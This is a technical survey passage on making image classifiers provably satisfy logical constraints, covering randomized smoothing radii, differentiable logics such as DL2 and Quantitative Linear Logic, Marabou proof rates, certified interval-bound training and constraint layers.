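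R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The formula applies to any classifier, including one that returns only the group. A tester can therefore count votes for 30, 50 and 80 km/h as votes for "speed limit". If this group receives a share p of the votes, the runner-up has at most 1 − p, and the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

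| Share of votes for the group | Guaranteed radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |

Pooling helps most when the votes are divided within a group. Suppose "30" has 0.50 of the votes, "50" has 0.49 and "stop" has 0.01. The guaranteed radius for "30" is only 0.003, but for "speed limit" it is 0.58. A system could return the exact sign when the sign's radius is large enough and only the group otherwise, which is a simple form of hierarchical certification.

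A share of votes is not a summed probability. A classifier might give the speed limits a total of 0.60 on every noisy copy, with "30" always the most probable class. The group would then have all the votes, although its probability violates the group constraint every time. To get closer to the constraint, a tester can average the group probability over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. If the average is m at the original image, the same mathematics shows that it is at least

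Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − R/σ)

at any image within a distance R, where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. With m = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the average is certain to stay at or above 0.98 only up to a distance of 0.07. The much larger radius of 0.58 guarantees only that it stays at or above 0.5.

Either guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, whose group probability may still violate the constraint. It also has a small chance of being wrong, since the tester estimates the shares from a sample. If all 1,000 noisy copies in a sample fall in the group, the tester can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 0.993. At σ = 0.25, this sample size limits the radius to 0.62, however stable the classifier is.

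These radii are Euclidean distances, so they are not directly comparable with the radius of 16/255 in the traffic-sign experiments, which limits the change to each value separately. In a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, changing all 3,072 values by 16/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 3.48. A Euclidean radius of 0.58 covers every image in which no value changes by more than about 2.7 brightness steps, roughly a sixth of the 16 steps over which the group constraint must hold.

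## 2025 to 2026: training for constraints that can be proved

A verifier can prove a constraint only for a network that satisfies it. Training against attacks removed fewer violations than its scores suggested, as the MNIST check with Marabou had already shown for a network trained with DL2. Flinkow and colleagues also give results for a fuzzy logic and for smaller radii on a poster about the same experiment. The table shows proofs as a share of all 500 images, including those on which Marabou timed out after 30 seconds.

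| Training (radius 0.4) | Proved at 0.2 | Proved at 0.3 | Proved at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 76.8% | 36.6% | 14.6% |
| Fuzzy logic | 73.6% | 31.4% | 5.4% |

The attack had found no violation for either the DL2 or the fuzzy network. Timeouts explain only part of the gap. At radius 0.4, Marabou finished on 293 images for the fuzzy network and proved the property for 27, so the other 266 should each have a violation that the attack missed.

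### Where the gradient disappears

In their May 2026 paper on Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), Flinkow and colleagues suggest a cause. With DL2 and the fuzzy logics, the loss is flat wherever the constraint holds, so an attack that starts at such a point stays there. Unless its random starting point happens to violate the constraint, the attack returns an image with zero loss, which contributes nothing to the training step. When the same attack is used to test the finished network, it misses violations for the same reason, so the network scores high.

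To test the scores, they attacked every network again with a loss built from their new logic, which is not flat. One experiment required the true digit in MNIST images to keep the largest logit within a radius of 0.2. For a network trained with Gödel logic, the attack using its training loss found no violation on 94.7% of the images. With the second attack, that figure fell to 0.3%, and Marabou proved the property for none of the images. The other three fuzzy logics did no better. Their networks were hardly more robust than one with ordinary training, which would be expected if the attacks during training had mostly stayed at their starting points.

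The fuzzy networks for traffic signs scored similarly, between 93% and 94%, under attacks on a loss that is also flat where the group constraint holds, so those scores may be too high for the same reason. A second attack with a loss that never goes flat would check this with little extra computation.

The clearest evidence for the explanation comes from a property with no "and" or "or", which requires the logit of the true class to stay above a fixed value. For this property, DL2 and QLL differ only in that DL2 replaces negative losses with zero. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Marabou proved the property for 24.2% of the images with DL2 and 93.4% with QLL. On Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.2, the figures were 15.2% and 99.0%. Attacks using each network's own loss had found no violations in any of these cases.

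This comparison still mixes two effects of a loss without a floor. Such a loss guides the attack, but it also keeps rewarding the network for a larger lead after the constraint holds, which makes the constraint easier to prove. Training DL2 with a stricter threshold would help to separate these effects, as would using the search from Fischer and colleagues (2019), which minimises the loss of the negated constraint. That loss has a slope where the original constraint holds, so part of DL2's weakness comes from how the later experiments used it.

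### Quantitative Linear Logic

QLL measures truth on the whole number line. Lower values are truer, and zero separates satisfied from violated. Writing A and B for the losses of two formulas, the rules are:

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≥ b | b − a |
| A and B | (1/p) · ln(exp(pA) + exp(pB)) |
| A or B | −(1/p) · ln(exp(−pA) + exp(−pB)) |
| not A | −A |

The positive constant p is the hardness. As p grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two losses and "or" the smaller. The slope of "A and B" with respect to A is

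exp(pA) / (exp(pA) + exp(pB))

This is a softmax over the losses, so the most violated part gets the largest share of the gradient and no part gets exactly zero.

In a made-up example, a classifier gives an image of a shirt a logit of 5 for "shirt", 3 for "sandal", 4 for "sneaker" and 1 for "ankle boot". The constraint requires "shirt" to have a higher logit than all three kinds of footwear, so the three comparisons have losses of −2, −1 and −4.

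| | DL2 | QLL, p = 1 | QLL, p = 5 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | −0.65 | −0.999 | −1 |
| Slope for "sandal" | 0 | 0.26 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Slope for "sneaker" | 0 | 0.71 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Slope for "ankle boot" | 0 | 0.04 | below 0.000001 | 0 |

An attack starting here has no gradient to follow with DL2. With QLL, the attack mainly raises the score for "sneaker" relative to "shirt", which is the shortest way to violate the constraint.

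A soft "and" of n parts can exceed the maximum by up to ln(n)/p. At p = 1, three leads of 0.5 give a loss of 0.60 although the constraint holds, which makes training stricter than necessary. A soft "or" can make a violated constraint appear satisfied. At p = 1, two alternatives that both fail by 0.3 give a loss of −0.39. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a loss of at most zero means satisfaction only for infinite p. The verifier checks the original constraint, so a soft loss cannot produce a false proof.

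Shadow-lifting conflicts with the ordinary rules of logic, and the design has to work around this. Varnai and Dimarogonas demonstrate the conflict with an example. Suppose that "A and A" always equals A and that regrouping the parts makes no difference. Three parts with the values 1, 1 and 1.1 then reduce to 1 and 1.1, and so do 1, 1.1 and 1.1. Both triples must therefore get the same value, but shadow-lifting requires the second triple to get a higher value because its second part is higher.

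In QLL, as in DL2 and the product logic, "A and A" does not equal A. Repeating A adds ln(2)/p to the loss, or 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 5. Varnai and Dimarogonas instead gave up the rule that terms can be regrouped without changing the result, which Affeldt and colleagues describe as traditionally central to the algebra of such logics.

Varnai and Dimarogonas also point out that in their logic, called STL in the experiments, improving one part can lower the score of the whole. Higher values are truer in this logic. With the softness constant set to 1 and one part at −1, raising the other part from 0 to 2 lowers the combined score from −0.83 to −0.95. In QLL, improving a part always improves the whole.

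### Clothing and footwear

The experiment closest to the group constraint separates clothing from footwear in Fashion-MNIST. It used small networks, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels, to keep verification computationally feasible. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs. Training, attacks and proofs all used a radius of 0.1.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Security, own loss | Security, QLL loss | Proved | Undecided |
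|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.4 ± 0.5% | – | 35.8 ± 11.1% | 19.0 ± 0.0% | 1.8 ± 2.5% |
| DL2 | 86.9 ± 0.8% | 99.8 ± 0.0% | 61.8 ± 7.8% | 31.0 ± 19.0% | 36.6 ± 11.8% |
| STL (softness 5) | 87.2 ± 0.5% | 99.8 ± 0.0% | 56.2 ± 6.7% | 25.8 ± 11.9% | 35.0 ± 5.5% |
| QLL, p = 1 | 84.4 ± 1.2% | 99.4 ± 0.2% | 99.4 ± 0.2% | 97.4 ± 2.5% | 2.0 ± 2.4% |
| QLL, p = 5 | 85.2 ± 1.7% | 99.0 ± 0.3% | 99.0 ± 0.3% | 87.2 ± 12.3% | 12.0 ± 11.7% |

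The paper's introduction reports 97.4% for QLL with p = 1, and its main table reports 87.2% with p = 5. The spread at p = 1 is 2.7 points in the introduction but 2.5 in the appendix. With only five runs and a spread of 12 points at p = 5, the advantage of p = 1 is uncertain.

The advantage of QLL over DL2 is much clearer. Images are "undecided" if Marabou reached its 30-second limit on them. Even if the constraint held on every undecided image, DL2 would average only 67.6%, well below the 87.2% that Marabou proved for QLL at p = 5. QLL loses 1.7 points of prediction accuracy at p = 5 and 2.5 at p = 1.

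Marabou checked a fixed random subset of the test images. Flinkow and colleagues do not state its size, but every average for this experiment is a multiple of 0.2%, which is consistent with 100 images over five runs. A sample that small adds several percentage points of uncertainty to each figure.

Some of the proofs are also trivial. Trousers and bags, a fifth of the dataset, belong to neither group, so the constraint holds for them whatever the network does. Marabou proved the constraint for exactly 19.0% of images in all five baseline runs, which suggests that 19 of the 100 images were trousers or bags and that it proved the constraint for none of the others. Without those 19 images, the shares would be 0% for the baseline, about 15% for DL2 and about 84% for QLL at p = 5.

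DL2 looks much better at half the training radius, where Marabou proved the constraint for 85.6% of the images, compared with 99.8% for QLL at p = 5. Training at a larger radius than the one used for verification may therefore partly make up for a weak attack.

The STL row doesn't fit the vanishing-gradient explanation. STL also uses the entire number line and has a nonzero gradient where a constraint holds, but Marabou proved even less for STL than for DL2. Flinkow and colleagues attribute this to STL's gradient, which often points in a different direction from that of the maximum. They also say that they cannot yet fully explain why QLL works, and that no theorem connects the value of its loss to the chance of a proof.

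The results for other constraints are mixed. Flinkow and colleagues write that QLL led to substantially higher proof rates on every constraint, but in their full results STL ties with QLL on the property with a single comparison. STL also matches QLL on a task with dice photographs, where the network must not predict two opposite faces at once. The best settings reached 82.4% for STL and 82.9% for QLL, compared with 13.5% for DL2.

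An earlier poster, *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics* by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, reported an even better result on dice, using a forerunner of QLL and a radius of 16/255. Marabou finished on 66 of 69 test images and proved the constraint for all 66, whereas it proved none for DL2. The 2026 figures are lower even though the radius was only 4/255. The reason is unclear because the two studies differ in the logic and in the accuracy of their networks.

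A stricter dice constraint required exactly one face from each opposite pair. Its form is the closest to "either high or low", because it rules out the middle ground between two alternatives. QLL again had the highest average, but Marabou proved the constraint for only 14.7% of the images (with a spread of 10.3 points), compared with 6.2% for the baseline. The difference is small for a test set of 68 images.

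### From single logits to sums

The clothing constraint compares single logits instead of summing probabilities, and it has no threshold like δ. Its proof rates are therefore not direct evidence about the group constraint, which requires a much larger lead at δ = 0.02.

The QLL loss transfers better than the proof rates. At p = 1, its "and" adds up exponentials of logits, as softmax does. (The following derivation uses the rules above and does not come from the paper.) Take the formula "some class in group g beats every class outside it". For one class k in the group, the "and" over all outside classes gives:

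ln Σ_(j not in g) exp(z_j − z_k) = LSE(rest) − z_k

The "or" over the classes in the group then gives:

−ln Σ_(k in g) exp(z_k − LSE(rest)) = LSE(rest) − LSE(g) = −D

D is the same quantity that a verifier has to bound to prove the group constraint. A suitable loss for the version of the constraint that names the true group is therefore:

L = ln((1 − δ)/δ) − D

This loss is at most zero exactly when the constraint holds, and the soft connectives introduce no error. It is −0.35 for the 30 km/h sign from the first section and about 0.9 for the altered copy. DL2 gives the original sign zero loss and zero slope, whereas the new loss always falls by 1 when D rises by 1. The group probability would be a poor substitute because softmax flattens near 1. At 0.986, the probability rises by only about 0.014 per unit of D.

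The label-free version needs an "or" between high and low. For one group at p = 1 and δ = 0.02, QLL gives:

3.89 − ln(exp(D) + exp(−D))

This is almost exactly zero at the two thresholds and has a nonzero slope everywhere except at a group probability of 0.5. An attack can therefore push a confident group towards the forbidden range. As with DL2, training still strengthens the leading group, whether or not it is the correct one.

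The derivation may also help explain why p = 1 had the highest proof rate. For a shirt, the clothing loss at p = 1 is the logarithm of the ratio of total footwear probability to the probability of "shirt". It reaches zero only when "shirt" is at least as probable as all footwear combined, so the network was trained towards a stricter condition than the one Marabou had to prove.

### Training on a computed bound

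Even a good attack finds only a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead:

loss at the attacked image ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ computed bound

If the bound is low, every image in the ball has a low loss, including images that no attack would find. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that bound propagation uses only standard operations, such as matrix multiplication, so gradient descent can reduce the bound like any other loss. In its flying-robot example, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

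Interval bounds extend easily to a group. Suppose they show that each logit z_k lies between l_k and u_k on the whole ball. The log-sum-exp function rises with each of its inputs, so D is at least:

D_low = LSE(l_k for k in g) − LSE(u_j for j not in g)

The training loss for the true group g can then be ln(1 + exp(−D_low)), which is the negative logarithm of the guaranteed group probability. In the five-class example, D is 4.24 at the original image. If every logit can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, D_low is 4.04 and the guaranteed probability is 0.983. The constraint at δ = 0.02 can be proved this way as long as no logit moves by more than 0.175. Bounds on the differences between logits would be tighter, because changes that raise all logits together would cancel out.

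A constraint containing an "or" is usually hard to prove with such bounds, because some images in the ball might satisfy one alternative and the rest the other. The group constraint avoids this problem for continuous networks, because bounding one group from below is enough. On labelled images, that should be the true group.

The main drawback of certified training is lower accuracy on unaltered images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe several ways to reduce the loss of accuracy. The oldest interval method begins with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts weight to the bound while the radius grows. MTL-IBP, a newer method, mixes the bound with the loss from an attack:

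α · computed bound + (1 − α) · loss at the attacked image

Another method, SABR, runs an attack, then computes bounds only for a small box around the point it found. The resulting loss reduces ordinary accuracy less, but it is not a true upper bound for the whole ball. All these networks still need a separate proof after training.

Kaulen and colleagues compared the methods across many trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, trying 300 settings for each method and dataset. The table shows the minimum accuracies they required during the search, which give a rough idea of the accuracies typical in this field.

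| Dataset | Radius | Minimum ordinary accuracy | Minimum certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40% | 25% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 20% | 15% |

At the small radii, better settings clearly improved on published results. SABR gained more than one point on both measures for CIFAR-10, and MTL-IBP gained about two points on both for Tiny ImageNet. At 8/255, all methods performed about equally well, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled since the first interval methods.

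Even these results are somewhat too optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice and chose the settings using the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, every method did worse.

The stalled progress at 8/255 is a concern for traffic signs, because experiments with the group constraint have used twice that radius. It might help that road signs are easier to recognise than the objects in CIFAR-10, and that confusion within a group does not violate the constraint. Flinkow and colleagues named certified training as a next step on both of their posters, but they still trained with attacks in their 2026 paper. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published proof rate for the group constraint on German traffic signs with either kind of training.

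Stating the constraint to a verifier has become easier. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0 of the verification competition's file format can express nonlinear operations, which the older version could not. A tester could in principle write the sum of exponentials into the specification instead of adding it to the network as extra layers. Support is still incomplete, and tools fell back on the old format for constructs they could not handle.

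### Building the constraint into the network

A constraint layer is a final layer that changes the network's output so that it always obeys a rule. For example, it can guarantee that a probability is at least 0.98 by raising any lower value to 0.98 and scaling down the other probabilities. Flinkow and colleagues list several such designs, including two for rules whose allowed outputs form a non-convex set, where a weighted average of two allowed outputs may be forbidden.

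The "either high or low" rule is an extreme case because, with six groups and δ = 0.02, the allowed outputs form six widely separated regions, one for each dominant group. A continuous layer would have to assign every image the same dominant group, so a useful layer must be discontinuous, as MultiplexNet's is.

Suppose a network gives the speed limits 0.51 and the mandatory signs 0.49, and the layer turns this into 0.98 and 0.02. A tiny change to the image reverses the network's values, which reverses the layer's values too. Both outputs satisfy the constraint. The network would score 100% on constraint accuracy, constraint security and verified satisfaction, although an attacker could easily switch the sign's group. The layer removes the forbidden range that made the constraint a test of robustness.

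The jump is also a problem for training. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) notes that layers which solve an optimisation problem with "or" rules typically have no usable derivative with respect to the network's weights. It proposes convexified layers, which replace the original problem with a convex one. For the group constraint, the simplest convex substitute would be useless on its own, because mixtures of the six allowed regions include every possible set of group probabilities. Another step would still have to choose the group, and that step would reintroduce the jump.

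*DisjunctiveNet* also points out that MultiplexNet can enforce only rules that are the same for every input. The label-free group constraint is such a rule. The safer version names the true group, so it changes with the image, and no layer can enforce it on a new image unless the kind of sign shown is already known.
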